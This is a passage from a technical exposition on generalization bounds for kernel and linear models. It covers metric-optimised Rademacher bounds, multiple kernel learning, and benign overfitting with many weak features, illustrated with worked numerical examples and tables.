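ΦᵀK⁻¹ε = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀε / √λⱼ) vⱼ.

The uⱼ are orthonormal, so the numbers uⱼᵀε are uncorrelated and each has variance σ². The covariance of the solutions with respect to the noise is therefore

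Cov(ŵ) = Σⱼ (σ²/λⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ.

If we redraw the noise, the solution typically moves by σ/√λⱼ along vⱼ, so it moves furthest in the weakest directions.

If the kernel matrix for 50 training examples has 25 eigenvalues equal to 1 and 25 equal to 10⁻⁴, the solutions spread by σ along each strong direction and by 100σ along each weak one. Their average squared distance from the centre is σ²(25 + 250,000), so a ball needs a radius of about 500σ to reach a typical solution. The ball also extends 500σ along the strong directions, where solutions are rarely more than 3σ from the centre. The trace of the kernel matrix is about 25, so the Rademacher bound for this ball is about 500σ × √25/50 = 50σ.

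The ellipsoid defined by the metric that gives direction vⱼ the weight λⱼ has a bound 50 times smaller than the ball's, although both sets reach the same solutions. In this metric, the rescaled kernel matrix is the identity, with trace 50, and a typical solution lies at a rescaled distance of √50 σ from the centre. The bound is therefore √50 σ × √50/50 = σ.

### An experiment with rescaled features

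Baratin and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 equally spaced points in an interval [−a, a] and 1,000 random features that approximate the Gaussian (RBF) kernel exp(−(x − x′)²). The feature matrix over all 1,000 points has the singular value decomposition Σⱼ √lⱼ ψⱼφⱼᵀ, where the ψⱼ are directions in label space and the φⱼ are directions in weight space.

Each point's label is the sign of ψ₁ at that point, with no noise. The eigenvectors are presumably numbered from zero, making ψ₁ the second strongest, because the strongest eigenvector of an exact Gaussian kernel has the same sign everywhere. The labels would then be positive on one half of the interval and negative on the other. The experiment trains the model on 50 of the points and repeats this for 100 different subsets.

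To vary the anisotropy without changing the directions, they replace each lⱼ with

lⱼᶜ = 1 + c(lⱼ − 1).

At c = 1 these are the original features. At c = 0 they are whitened, meaning that all directions have the same strength.

Once centred on their mean, the 100 solutions form a cloud in the plane of φ₁ and φ₁₀ that becomes very anisotropic as c approaches 1. The labels contain no noise, so the spread comes entirely from the choice of training points. The ℓ2 bound becomes increasingly loose and no longer follows the shape of the test error. Baratin and colleagues report that the bound optimised over metrics does not have this problem.

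The definition of lⱼᶜ shows where the growth comes from. If K is the kernel matrix of a training subset at c = 1, then the kernel matrix at any other c is

K_c = (1 − c)I + cK.

The eigenvectors uⱼ are therefore the same for every c above zero, and only the eigenvalues change, from λⱼ to 1 − c + cλⱼ. Each feature vector has a squared length close to 1, so the trace stays near 50. All the growth in the bound comes from the weights:

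‖ŵ‖² = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀy)² / (1 − c + cλⱼ).

Most eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel are tiny, and along their eigenvectors the denominator is about 1 − c. If a tenth of the label vector's squared length lies along these eigenvectors, the ℓ2 bound is at least √(0.1/(1 − c)), which is 3.2 at c = 0.99 and 32 at c = 0.9999. Labels that jump from −1 to +1 tend to have components along them, because the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are smooth.

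The predictions change far less. At a point x outside the training set, the inner products with the training features are c·k(x, xᵢ), since the identity matrix contributes nothing between different points. The prediction is therefore

f(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)αᵢ,  with  α = (K + ((1 − c)/c)·I)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression on the original features with a penalty of (1 − c)/c. Raising c from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the penalty from about 0.01 to 0.0001 and increases the ℓ2 bound tenfold. With noiseless labels, there is little reason to expect test error to change that much.

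At c = 0, the solutions form a round cloud that an ℓ2 ball describes well. But the penalty is then infinite, and the model predicts exactly zero at every point outside the training set, so it has learned nothing about new points.

### The best metric for a given set of labels

Write aⱼ = uⱼᵀy for the component of the labels along uⱼ. Baratin and colleagues consider metrics that stretch or shrink the directions vⱼ without rotating them:

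g = Σⱼ νⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ + (the identity on directions orthogonal to the training features),

where every νⱼ is positive. Rescaling the features with such a metric changes the eigenvalue λⱼ to λⱼ/νⱼ and leaves uⱼ and vⱼ alone. The bound is ‖ŵ‖_A · √(Tr K_A)/n, with

‖ŵ‖_A² = Σⱼ νⱼaⱼ²/λⱼ  and  Tr K_A = Σⱼ λⱼ/νⱼ.

Increasing νⱼ makes the weights longer and the features shorter. To find the best compromise, differentiate the product of the two sums with respect to νⱼ and set the result to zero:

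(aⱼ²/λⱼ) · Tr K_A − (λⱼ/νⱼ²) · ‖ŵ‖_A² = 0.

Solving for νⱼ gives Proposition 14 of the paper:

νⱼ = C · λⱼ/|aⱼ|.

The constant C can be any positive number, because multiplying every νⱼ by the same factor doesn't change the product. After the rescaling, the eigenvalues λⱼ/νⱼ are proportional to |aⱼ|. In other words, the best metric removes the original strengths of the directions and gives each one a new strength proportional to its component in the labels. (The paper also applies the optimisation at each training step, as a model of what happens in neural networks.)

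The value of the bound at this optimum follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any choice of νⱼ,

Σⱼ |aⱼ| = Σⱼ (√(νⱼ/λⱼ) |aⱼ|) · √(λⱼ/νⱼ) ≤ ‖ŵ‖_A · √(Tr K_A).

The two sides are equal exactly when the two factors in the sum are proportional to each other, which again gives νⱼ = C·λⱼ/|aⱼ|. If some aⱼ is zero, the bound approaches its smallest value as that νⱼ grows without limit. The optimised bound is therefore

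(1/n) Σⱼ |uⱼᵀy|.

This formula follows from Proposition 14 but is not stated in it. It is an ℓ1 norm of the labels in the basis of the eigenvectors uⱼ, and the eigenvalues cancel.

### How a choice of metric turns ℓ2 into ℓ1

The same thing happens whenever someone minimises a squared ℓ2 norm over diagonal metrics with a fixed budget. *Geometry-dependent matching pursuit* (2024) lists the identity among its mathematical tools:

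‖x‖₁² = min Σᵢ xᵢ²/ηᵢ,

where the minimum is over nonnegative numbers ηᵢ that add up to 1. The best choice is ηᵢ = |xᵢ|/‖x‖₁. For x = (3, 1), equal shares of 1/2 give 18 + 2 = 20. Shares of 3/4 and 1/4 give 12 + 4 = 16, which is (3 + 1)². In Proposition 14, the share ηⱼ is the fraction of the trace of K_A that belongs to direction j.

The identity can be drawn in two dimensions. For a fixed pair of shares, the points with x₁²/η₁ + x₂²/η₂ ≤ 1 form an ellipse. Each ellipse fits inside the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, and together the ellipses fill it. Allowing any diagonal metric therefore replaces a single ellipse with the diamond, which is the unit ball of the ℓ1 norm.

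Multiple kernel learning relies on this too. It fits a predictor while choosing how to mix a set of given kernels, with nonnegative mixing weights ηᵢ that add up to 1. *Fixing the NTK* (2023) shows in a short derivation that this amounts to grouping the predictor's weights by kernel and penalising the square of the sum of the groups' ℓ2 norms. Dividing each group by √ηᵢ turns the choice of metric into a rescaling of the features. If each kernel contains just one feature, the penalty becomes ordinary ℓ1 regularisation, as *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) points out.

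However, multiple kernel learning uses the metric to select a solution, and tends to select sparse ones. Proposition 14 uses the metric only to measure a solution that gradient descent has already found with the ordinary ℓ2 norm.

### Numbers for fifty examples

With n = 50 and labels of ±1, the squared components aⱼ² always add up to 50, and the optimised bound depends only on how evenly that total is spread across the components.

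If the labels lie along a single eigenvector, one component is √50 ≈ 7.07 and the rest are zero, so the bound is 7.07/50 ≈ 0.14. If the labels are random, each aⱼ is roughly Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, so the bound, which is the average of |aⱼ|, is about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. If the labels are spread evenly over k eigenvectors, the bound is √(k/n), so the optimised bound in effect measures how many eigenvectors are needed to represent the labels.

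The table compares this with two fixed choices of metric, for the earlier example in which half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 10⁻⁴. Whitening sets νⱼ = λⱼ, which makes the bound ‖y‖/√n, and this equals 1 for any ±1 labels.

| Labels | ℓ2 norm | Whitening | Optimised νⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along one strong eigenvector | 0.71 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Random | 50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Along one weak eigenvector | 71 | 1 | 0.14 |

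A class of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 has a Rademacher complexity of at most 1, so the 50 in the ℓ2 column is useless as a description of what the model can do. Almost all of that 50 comes from the weak half of the eigenvalues. Without them, the sum in ‖ŵ‖² would be about 25 instead of 250,025.

The optimised bound separates the first two rows, and the gap widens with more training examples. The bound for labels along one eigenvector falls as 1/√n, while the bound for random labels stays at 0.80, as it should, because nothing can predict random labels.

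With only 50 examples, however, even the best entry in the table gives a weak guarantee. An interpolator of ±1 labels has a margin of 1 on every training example, so the error bound is twice the complexity plus a confidence term. At 95% confidence, the bound for the best entry is 0.28 + 0.58 = 0.86, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. At this sample size, the table is useful only for comparing rows.

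### What disappears with the eigenvalues

The bottom row of the table is harder to defend, because labels along a weak eigenvector get the same 0.14 as labels along a strong one.

The minimum-norm interpolator recovers little of the true weight in a direction much weaker than the effective ridge penalty κ, as the formulas for random training sets showed. A target in such a direction is therefore among the hardest for this model to learn, so the ℓ2 bound, though loose, at least puts the first and third rows in the right order.

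The eigenvalues cancel because the optimisation removes the dependence on units. The weight along vⱼ is aⱼ/√λⱼ, and the feature in that direction has length √λⱼ over the training inputs. Their product is aⱼ, whatever the units. The same calculation works for any fixed list of features φⱼ and weights wⱼ: the best diagonal metric gives a bound of

(1/n) Σⱼ |wⱼ| · ‖φⱼ‖,

where ‖φⱼ‖ is the length of the vector of values that feature j takes on the training inputs. For the function φ₁ + φ₂ from the example about units, this is 2/√n, whether φ₂ is in the original units or in units ten or a hundred times larger.

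Optimising the bound over metrics solves the problem of units, but it also removes the bound's dependence on the strengths of the features, even though these strengths determine which interpolator gradient descent selects. Two models with the same eigenvectors uⱼ and different eigenvalues have the same optimised bound, even if their predictions on new inputs are very different.

The Gaussian-kernel experiment is an example of this. The eigenvectors of K_c don't depend on c, so for a given training subset the optimised bound is the same for every c above zero. This is why it doesn't blow up like the ℓ2 bound, but it would stay flat whatever the test error did. At c = 0 the optimised bound is not well defined, because all the eigenvalues are equal and any orthonormal basis is a set of eigenvectors. Depending on the basis, the bound can be anything from 0.14 (if one eigenvector points along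 the labels) to 1 (if the labels are spread evenly across the eigenvectors).

The experiment is good evidence that the explosion of the ℓ2 bound is an artefact of the metric, but much weaker evidence that the optimised bound tracks test error.

In the later paper *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) define an "effective span dimension" that depends on the eigenvalues as well as the target and the noise level. They study a sequence model (a simplified form of regression in which one observes each coefficient with noise) and prove that when this dimension is at most K, the best achievable worst-case excess error scales as σ²K, where σ² is the noise variance. The optimised Rademacher bound also behaves like a count of dimensions, but it uses only the labels and the eigenvectors, not the eigenvalues.

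### A metric chosen after the fact

The more basic objection is that the metric in Proposition 14 is chosen after seeing the data, whereas the error guarantee requires a class fixed in advance. The training inputs determine the directions vⱼ, and the labels determine how far to stretch them. Baratin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the optimised norm depends on the sample, so their bound doesn't directly give a high-probability bound on test error. They leave the fuller analysis to future work.

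Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example of what can go wrong. The task is to learn a function on the integers modulo 19 from three observations: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which belongs to the class of 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀. But the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, and it predicts 9 at x = 0 instead of 0.

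The cubic is one of 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, a class large enough that one might distrust the function. It is also one of only 361 polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Someone who looks at the data first can always find a small class containing the function they ended up with, so the size of that class is no reason to trust the function.

For metrics, the extreme version is easy to write down. Proposition 14 allows stretching along the vⱼ but no rotation. Suppose we drop that restriction and choose

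g⁻¹ = ŵŵᵀ + tI

with a tiny positive t. As t goes to zero, the rescaled kernel matrix tends to ΦŵŵᵀΦᵀ = yyᵀ, which has trace n for ±1 labels, and the rescaled norm of ŵ tends to 1. The bound becomes √n/n = 1/√n. With 50 examples that is 0.14 for every possible set of labels, including random ones. With a completely free choice of metric, the bound can no longer distinguish signal from noise at all.

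The 0.80 for random labels in the table therefore depends on keeping the eigenvectors fixed. The eigenvectors carry information because the strong ones of a Gaussian kernel are smooth functions and many targets are smooth, but this information comes from the choice of kernel, before any optimisation of the metric.

The ball's centre raises the same issue as its shape. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding a fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the random signs average to zero. A ball of weights around any vector w₀ therefore has the same complexity as a ball of the same radius around zero. The radius matters, but small weights look special because the usual proof states the bound in terms of the largest norm in the class. They conclude that the bound gives no reason to prefer functions with small norms. That preference must come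 from a belief, held before seeing the data, that good solutions lie near zero in the chosen metric.

### Bounds that hold for many metrics at once

The optimised bound is valid only if it holds simultaneously for a whole family of metrics. If we fix the family before seeing the labels and bound the complexity of the union of the corresponding classes, we can then use the labels to choose the best metric.

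The bound is worthless if the family contains every metric. Consider all metrics with Tr K_A ≤ n, and for each one the class of functions with ‖w‖_A ≤ 1. Each class has a complexity of at most 1/√n. But by the construction with ŵŵᵀ, for any set of ±1 labels some class in the family contains a function that fits them as closely as we like. The union of the classes therefore has a complexity of at least 1.

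Fixing the directions in advance and leaving only the stretching free changes the result completely. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels*, study mixtures of p given kernels with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If no kernel exceeds R² on the diagonal and the norm in the mixed kernel is at most M, they prove that

R̂ ≤ √(2e⌈ln p⌉) · MR/√n

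for all the mixtures together. For a single fixed kernel the bound is MR/√n, so the freedom to choose costs a factor of √(2e⌈ln p⌉). That is about 6.2 for 1,000 kernels and 8.7 for a million. *Regularization Techniques for Learning with Matrices* (2009) reaches the same logarithmic dependence by another route.

Earlier bounds were much worse. One of the first for mixtures of kernels grew as √(p/n), which discourages using many kernels, and another was always larger than 1. The bound of Cortes and colleagues also depends on how the mixing weights are restricted. If their squares add up to 1 instead of the weights themselves, the factor in the bound becomes 2p^(1/4), or about 11 for 1,000 kernels.

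When every kernel consists of one feature, the union of all the classes is the set of functions with ‖w‖₁ ≤ M, by the identity with the shares ηᵢ. A direct argument then shows why the price is only logarithmic. For given random signs, the best function in an ℓ1 ball puts all its weight on the single feature that agrees with them most. The complexity is therefore M/n times the average size of the largest of P random sums. Each sum is typically of size R√n or less, and the largest of P such sums is on average at most R√(2n ln(2P)). This gives

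R̂ ≤ MR · √(2 ln(2P)/n).

With 1,000 features the factor is 3.9. Suppose the labels equal one of the features, which takes only the values ±1, so that M = R = 1. With 50 examples the valid bound is 0.55, compared with 0.14 if someone happened to choose the right metric in advance. The valid bound needs about 760 examples to reach 0.14.

Optimising over metrics increases the bound only modestly, but the bound requires features that are fixed before the data are seen. It therefore doesn't apply to Proposition 14, where the directions vⱼ come from the training inputs. A good bound also doesn't guarantee that learning the metric will work well in practice. Cortes and colleagues mention the "somewhat disappointing performance" of most experiments with learned kernels at the time.

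Another approach lets the kernel depend on the training data but limits how much. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a kernel that sums inner products of loss gradients over training. An earlier bound for the same kernel took the worst case over all kernels that any training set could produce, and one of its terms could grow as n². Chen and colleagues first prove that replacing one training example moves the trained weights by an amount of order 1/n. Kernels from different training sets are then close to each other with high probability, so the class to cover is much smaller. The resulting bound has the usual form of a norm times the square root of a trace, and it holds with high probability even though the kernel comes from the training data. For non-convex losses, the stability estimate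 grows exponentially with training time in the worst case.

The metric in Proposition 14 is not always stable in this way. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the training inputs can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle. If the labels have a component of 1 along each eigenvector, a 45-degree rotation can change these components to √2 and 0. Their contribution to the optimised bound then falls from 2 to 1.41, although the kernel matrix and the labels have hardly changed.

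## Regression with many weak features

A model overfits benignly when it fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts new examples almost as well as the best possible model. The weights that fit the noise must therefore have little effect on new predictions. Many weak features make this possible, but fitting noise with them takes large weights, so the ℓ2 norm grows even as the test error falls.

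*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a simple version with Gaussian inputs. The labels depend only on d signal features, each with variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². Another m features are irrelevant and have variance λ_n/m each, so their total variance is λ_n for any m. With d fixed, m goes to infinity first, and then the sample size n does, with λ_n growing more slowly than n.

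### Weak features as a ridge penalty

Write Φ_s and Φ_w for the signal and weak columns of the feature matrix. The kernel matrix is the sum of Φ_sΦ_sᵀ and Φ_wΦ_wᵀ. Each diagonal entry of the second term adds up the squares of m tiny features, which comes to about λ_n. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent vectors and has a typical size of λ_n/√m, which vanishes. As m grows, therefore,

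K → Φ_sΦ_sᵀ + λ_n I.

The signal weights of the minimum-norm interpolator become Φ_sᵀ(Φ_sΦ_sᵀ + λ_n I)⁻¹y, which is the ridge solution on the signal features with penalty λ_n. The weak weights fit the residuals of that ridge solution at the training points. They contribute almost nothing at a new point, because its weak features are nearly orthogonal to those of every training example. The interpolator therefore fits every noisy label but makes nearly the same predictions at new points as ridge regression on the signal features alone. In the Gaussian-kernel experiment, the term (1 − c)I acted as the penalty in the same way.

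The norm follows from ‖ŵ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y. The matrix K has d eigenvalues near n + λ_n and n − d eigenvalues near λ_n, so when λ_n and d are small compared with n,

‖ŵ‖² ≈ ‖w*‖² + σ²n/λ_n.

(The RKHS norm of a kernel classifier also grows when the labels are noisy.) The total test error, including the noise in the new labels, is approximately

σ² + ‖w*‖²·(λ_n/(n + λ_n))² + σ²·dn/(n + λ_n)².

In an example with σ² = 1, ten signal features and ‖w*‖² = 1, the squared norm is about 101 and the test error is 1.001 when n = 10,000 and λ_n = 100. When n = 1,000,000 and λ_n = 1,000, the squared norm is about 1,001 and the test error is 1.00001. The squared norm grows about tenfold while the test error gets closer to its minimum of 1.

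### Norm times trace

Zhou and colleagues prove that if λ_n also goes to infinity, the squared norm multiplied by E‖x‖²/n tends to σ². Here x is the full feature vector of an input, and E‖x‖² is the trace of the feature covariance, d + λ_n. Since Tr K is about n·E‖x‖², the product is approximately the square of the Rademacher bound for a ball of radius ‖ŵ‖.

The product is 1.1 + 0.011‖w*‖² in the first example and 1.01 + 0.001‖w*‖² in the second, so when ‖w*‖² is small it is about 1.1 and 1.01 respectively. The product does reflect learning, because if ‖w*‖² is 10, predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 11, while the product for the interpolator at n = 10,000 is 1.21.

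Perhaps the norm fails to track generalisation only when we compare training sets of different sizes, since more data means more noise to fit. To check, the next table keeps n at 10,000 and changes only the strength of the weak features, again with ‖w*‖² = 1.

| λ_n | Squared norm | Squared norm × (10 + λ_n)/n | Squared norm × λ_n/n | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.001 |
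| 100 | 101 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.009 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.83 |

The norm falls all the way down the table as the error rises. The bottom rows have small weights because the implicit penalty is so strong that the model learns little. The product with the full trace is accurate for most rows but overestimates the error in the first, where the signal features supply half of the trace. Leaving these features out of the trace, as in the fourth column, fixes this, and a theorem discussed below justifies doing so.

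### Discounting the weak directions

Nearly all of the norm lies in weak directions that hardly matter for prediction. An obvious remedy is to measure the same solution in a metric that counts those directions less, such as

‖w_s‖² + s‖w_w‖²,

where w_s and w_w are the signal and weak weights and s is below 1. Setting s = λ_n/n stops the growth: the squared norm is now about ‖w*‖² + σ², which is 2 in both of the original examples.

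But the rescaled weak features are stronger by the same factor. Their total variance becomes λ_n/s = n, and the trace rises from 110 to 10,010 in the first example and from 1,010 to 1,000,010 in the second. Norm times trace over n is then about 2 in both cases, which is the error of predicting zero everywhere. The new norm does not grow, but the bound based on it no longer shows that the model has learned anything. Using the covariance Σ itself as the metric would again amount to counting features, and there are infinitely many here.

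The best s balances the two factors. It equals λ_n‖w*‖/(σ√(nd)), about 0.32 in both examples, and lowers the product from 1.11 to 1.06 in one and from 1.011 to 1.006 in the other. The ordinary ℓ2 norm is therefore close to the best choice within this family. In the Gaussian-kernel experiment, by contrast, the ℓ2 bound became very large, because strong directions dominated the trace. Here the weak directions are so numerous that they make up most of it.

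### Why the whole ball is too large

A uniform convergence bound, such as the Rademacher bound, limits the gap between test and training error for every function in a class at once. The natural class here is the ball of weight vectors whose ℓ2 norm is at most that of ŵ, but the bound for this class fails badly.

To see why, let w* = 0, σ² = 1 and n/λ_n = 100, so that ‖ŵ‖² is about 100. Some vector v of weak weights reproduces the first signal feature at every training point and has squared length n/λ_n = 100. Giving that signal feature a weight of 7.07 and adding −0.707v produces a vector of squared length 50 + 50 = 100, so it lies in the ball.

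The weak part contributes nothing on new inputs, so the test error is 1 + 7.07² = 51. It cancels a little of the signal weight on the training inputs, so the training error is 1 + 6.36² = 41.5. The gap is 9.5, compared with about 1 for ŵ. In general, this construction gives a gap of √(n/λ_n) − ½, which grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest absolute gap in the ball diverges.

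The usual two-sided bound stays loose even when the class is restricted to the typical outputs of the training algorithm. Flipping the sign of every weak feature in a training set gives an equally likely training set. With no signal features, the interpolator of the flipped set predicts −y on the original set, so its error there is 4σ², while its test error is close to σ². This gap of 3σ² is harmless because the function does better on new data than on the original set, but a two-sided bound still has to cover it.

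The troublesome functions in both examples fit the training labels poorly, and excluding them changes the picture. Every interpolator has the form ŵ + z with Φz = 0. To change a signal weight by t without changing the training predictions, z must include −tv, which has squared length t²n/λ_n. A vector z therefore adds at most about ‖z‖²λ_n/n to the test error. If the interpolator is at most α times as long as ŵ, Pythagoras gives ‖z‖² ≤ (α² − 1)‖ŵ‖², and the worst test error is about

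σ² + (α² − 1)·(σ²n/λ_n)·(λ_n/n) = α²σ².

Zhou and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit. An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum can have a test error of up to 1.21σ². This matters in practice because training rarely finds the minimum-norm interpolator exactly. The result also shows that a small norm is informative here only when the model fits the training data perfectly.

### The bound for an arbitrary norm

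Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to any feature covariance and any norm, provided the inputs are Gaussian. Every norm has a dual norm, ‖x‖_* = max ⟨w, x⟩ over all w with ‖w‖ = 1. With high probability, all interpolators with ‖w‖ ≤ B satisfy

test error ≤ (1 + γ)·(B·E‖x‖_*)²/n,

where B is at least ‖w*‖ and γ is small in large, suitably spread-out problems. For the rescaled norm ‖w‖_A the dual norm is ‖A⁻¹x‖₂, so the right-hand side is at most (1 + γ)·B²·Tr(A⁻¹Σ(A⁻¹)ᵀ)/n. This is norm times trace in the metric A. As before, the metric has to be fixed before the data arrive.

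The theorem also permits splitting the covariance into a strong part Σ₁ and a weak part Σ₂ and using only the weak part in the trace. The price is a term in γ of order √(rank Σ₁/n). This is what justifies the fourth column of the table. With a bound on the length of the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator, the result becomes

test error of ŵ ≤ (1 + small terms)·(σ + ‖w*‖√(Tr Σ₂/n))².

The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the size of the largest feature. Koehler and colleagues show that minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolation can also overfit benignly, though in their example the number of weak features must grow faster than exponentially in n.

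That result depends on Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* replaces the Gaussian features with features that take only the values ±s, and finds noise distributions for which the excess error is at least σ²·ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With exponentially many such features, every pattern of n signs appears among the columns. The smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the residuals then depends only on the largest residual, so one extreme label can determine the signal weight. With Gaussian features, this norm depends on the sum of squared residuals, which is much more stable. For ℓp norms with p above 1, the paper proves that benign overfitting still occurs for a wide class of non-Gaussian inputs, but the number of weak features needed increases as p approaches 1.

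### Models that fit only part of the noise

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, drop the requirement of a perfect fit. For Gaussian data, and ignoring smaller terms, they prove

√(test error) ≤ √(training error) + ‖w‖√(Tr Σ₂/n).

An earlier bound of this type had a hidden factor of 200,000·log³n. Such a factor is harmless when the complexity term tends to zero, but here that term tends to the noise level, so the bound can show that overfitting is benign only if the factor is exactly 1.

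The weak-feature model shows how the two terms of the bound trade off. Let w* = 0 and σ = 1, and add an explicit ridge penalty μ. The fit then leaves a fraction μ/(λ_n + μ) of the training-label noise unfitted, and this fraction equals the square root of the training error. The second term is λ_n/(λ_n + μ), so the two terms always add up to 1. As μ falls from infinity to zero, the norm rises from 0 to √(n/λ_n), while the bound stays at the noise level.

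When there is a signal, the test error flattens once the norm of the fitted weights exceeds that of w*. The paper's experiment uses 600 examples, one signal feature of weight 1, noise variance 0.5 and 12,000 weak features with total variance 30. The formula above gives the interpolator a squared norm of about 11. The measured test error hardly changes along the ridge path as the squared norm grows from 1 to that of the interpolator.

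Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to other losses in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. The Moreau envelope of a loss is a smoothed version of it, defined as the minimum over u of loss(u, y) + t(u − prediction)². For all t simultaneously, the training error plus t times the squared complexity term bounds the test error measured with this envelope. For squared loss, the envelope is t/(1 + t) times the loss, and choosing the best t recovers the optimistic-rate bound.

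### Effective rank

How many weak directions are enough? Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answer with two measures of effective rank. Order the eigenvalues of Σ from largest to smallest and remove the first k. Then

r_k = (Σ_{j>k} sⱼ)/s_{k+1}  and  R_k = (Σ_{j>k} sⱼ)²/Σ_{j>k} sⱼ².

Both equal the number of remaining directions when these are equally strong, and both are smaller when a few of them dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is small compared with n, fitting the noise adds an error of order

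σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* strong directions, and the second is the error from absorbing the remaining noise in the weak ones. Upper and lower bounds on this part of the error agree up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all tend to zero. The last condition ensures that the model still learns the signal.

In the weak-feature model, k* is the number of signal features and R_{k*} is the number of weak ones. With n = 10,000 examples, ten signal features and a million weak ones, the two terms k*/n and n/R_{k*} are 0.001 and 0.01.

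Isotropic features fail the condition on r₀, which equals P and so exceeds n. Eigenvalues that decay as k^(−α) with α above 1 fail because r_k is about k/(α − 1), which makes k* proportional to n, so the error from fitting noise does not vanish. In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed covariance, the eigenvalues must decay almost too slowly to have a finite sum, as in 1/(k·ln^β(k + 1)) with β above 1. A wider range of decays works in finite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that even exponentially decaying eigenvalues permit benign overfitting if the same small variance is added to each of far more than n directions, as long as the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

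Koehler and colleagues obtain slightly weaker sufficient conditions for benign overfitting, one of which is that ‖w*‖²·Tr Σ₂/n tends to zero. If the target w* has a fixed nonzero norm, Tr Σ₂/n must therefore tend to zero. The noise contributes about σ²n/Tr Σ₂ to the squared ℓ2 norm of the fitted weights, so that norm must go to infinity when these conditions hold.

### A limit on bounds that use only the learned model

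Effective ranks depend on the covariance, which is hard to estimate from n examples in so many dimensions. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, consider bounds on excess error that use only the learned weights, the sample size and the confidence level, which includes any function of ‖ŵ‖ and n. They prove that if such a bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and doesn't worsen sharply with more data, then there are problems with Gaussian inputs where the excess error is at most of order 1/√n but the bound stays above a constant. This happens for most sample sizes, with probability at least one half.

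The proof compares two problems. In one, the inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set, so test inputs often repeat training inputs. At an input that appeared once in training, the interpolator returns its noisy training label. A new label at that input has independent noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ², and the excess error can't vanish.

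In the second problem, every input is new and overfitting is benign. Bartlett and Long choose its labels so that its training sets have the same distribution (with a random sample size) as those from the first problem after repeated inputs are merged and their labels averaged. The learned weights therefore have the same distribution, so a bound large enough for the first problem must also be large for the second.

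Koehler and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict their theorem. Their bound relies on the training error being zero, and it applies to total test error, not the excess above the noise. It also assumes Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite list. For a related reason, we can tell in practice that a model with a norm times trace of 1.1 is nearly optimal only if we know that the noise variance is about 1.

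### A target along one strong direction

So far the weak features have had a total variance much smaller than n. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, study what happens when it is larger. In their model, one direction (the spike) has variance 1 + γ and every other direction has variance 1. Let c = P/n be above 1. For a target of length 1 along the spike, their formula for the excess error simplifies to

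R = σ²/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c)·c²(1 + γ)/(c + γ)².

The large-sample formulas from the isotropic case extend to this covariance and give a squared norm of (1 + γ)/(c + γ) + σ²/(c − 1). The table uses c = 100 and σ² = 1, with n large enough that the trace divided by n is 100.

| Spike strength γ | Squared norm | Squared norm × trace/n | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 52 | 26 |
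| 10,000 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 101 | 1.02 |

Neither the norm nor the norm times the trace tracks the error here. The product tracks it only when ‖w*‖²·Tr Σ₂/n is small, and in this case that quantity is 100.

Li and Sonthalia call overfitting benign if the excess error tends to zero as c grows, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For an aligned target, a constant γ gives tempered overfitting. If γ grows with c but more slowly than c², overfitting is catastrophic. It is tempered when γ is proportional to c², and benign when γ grows faster than c². A target orthogonal to the spike gives tempered overfitting throughout. Alignment lowers the error only when γ exceeds c(c − 2), which is 9,800 in the table.

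Shrinkage causes the poor results in the middle range. The many other directions act as a ridge penalty, so the interpolator recovers only a fraction (1 + γ)/(c + γ) of the weight along the spike. At γ = 100, about half the weight is missing, and because the feature it multiplies has variance 101, the error is about 25. "Catastrophic" is a little too strong here, because the target's variance also grows with γ. Predicting zero would give an excess error of 101, so the interpolator still removes about three quarters of it.

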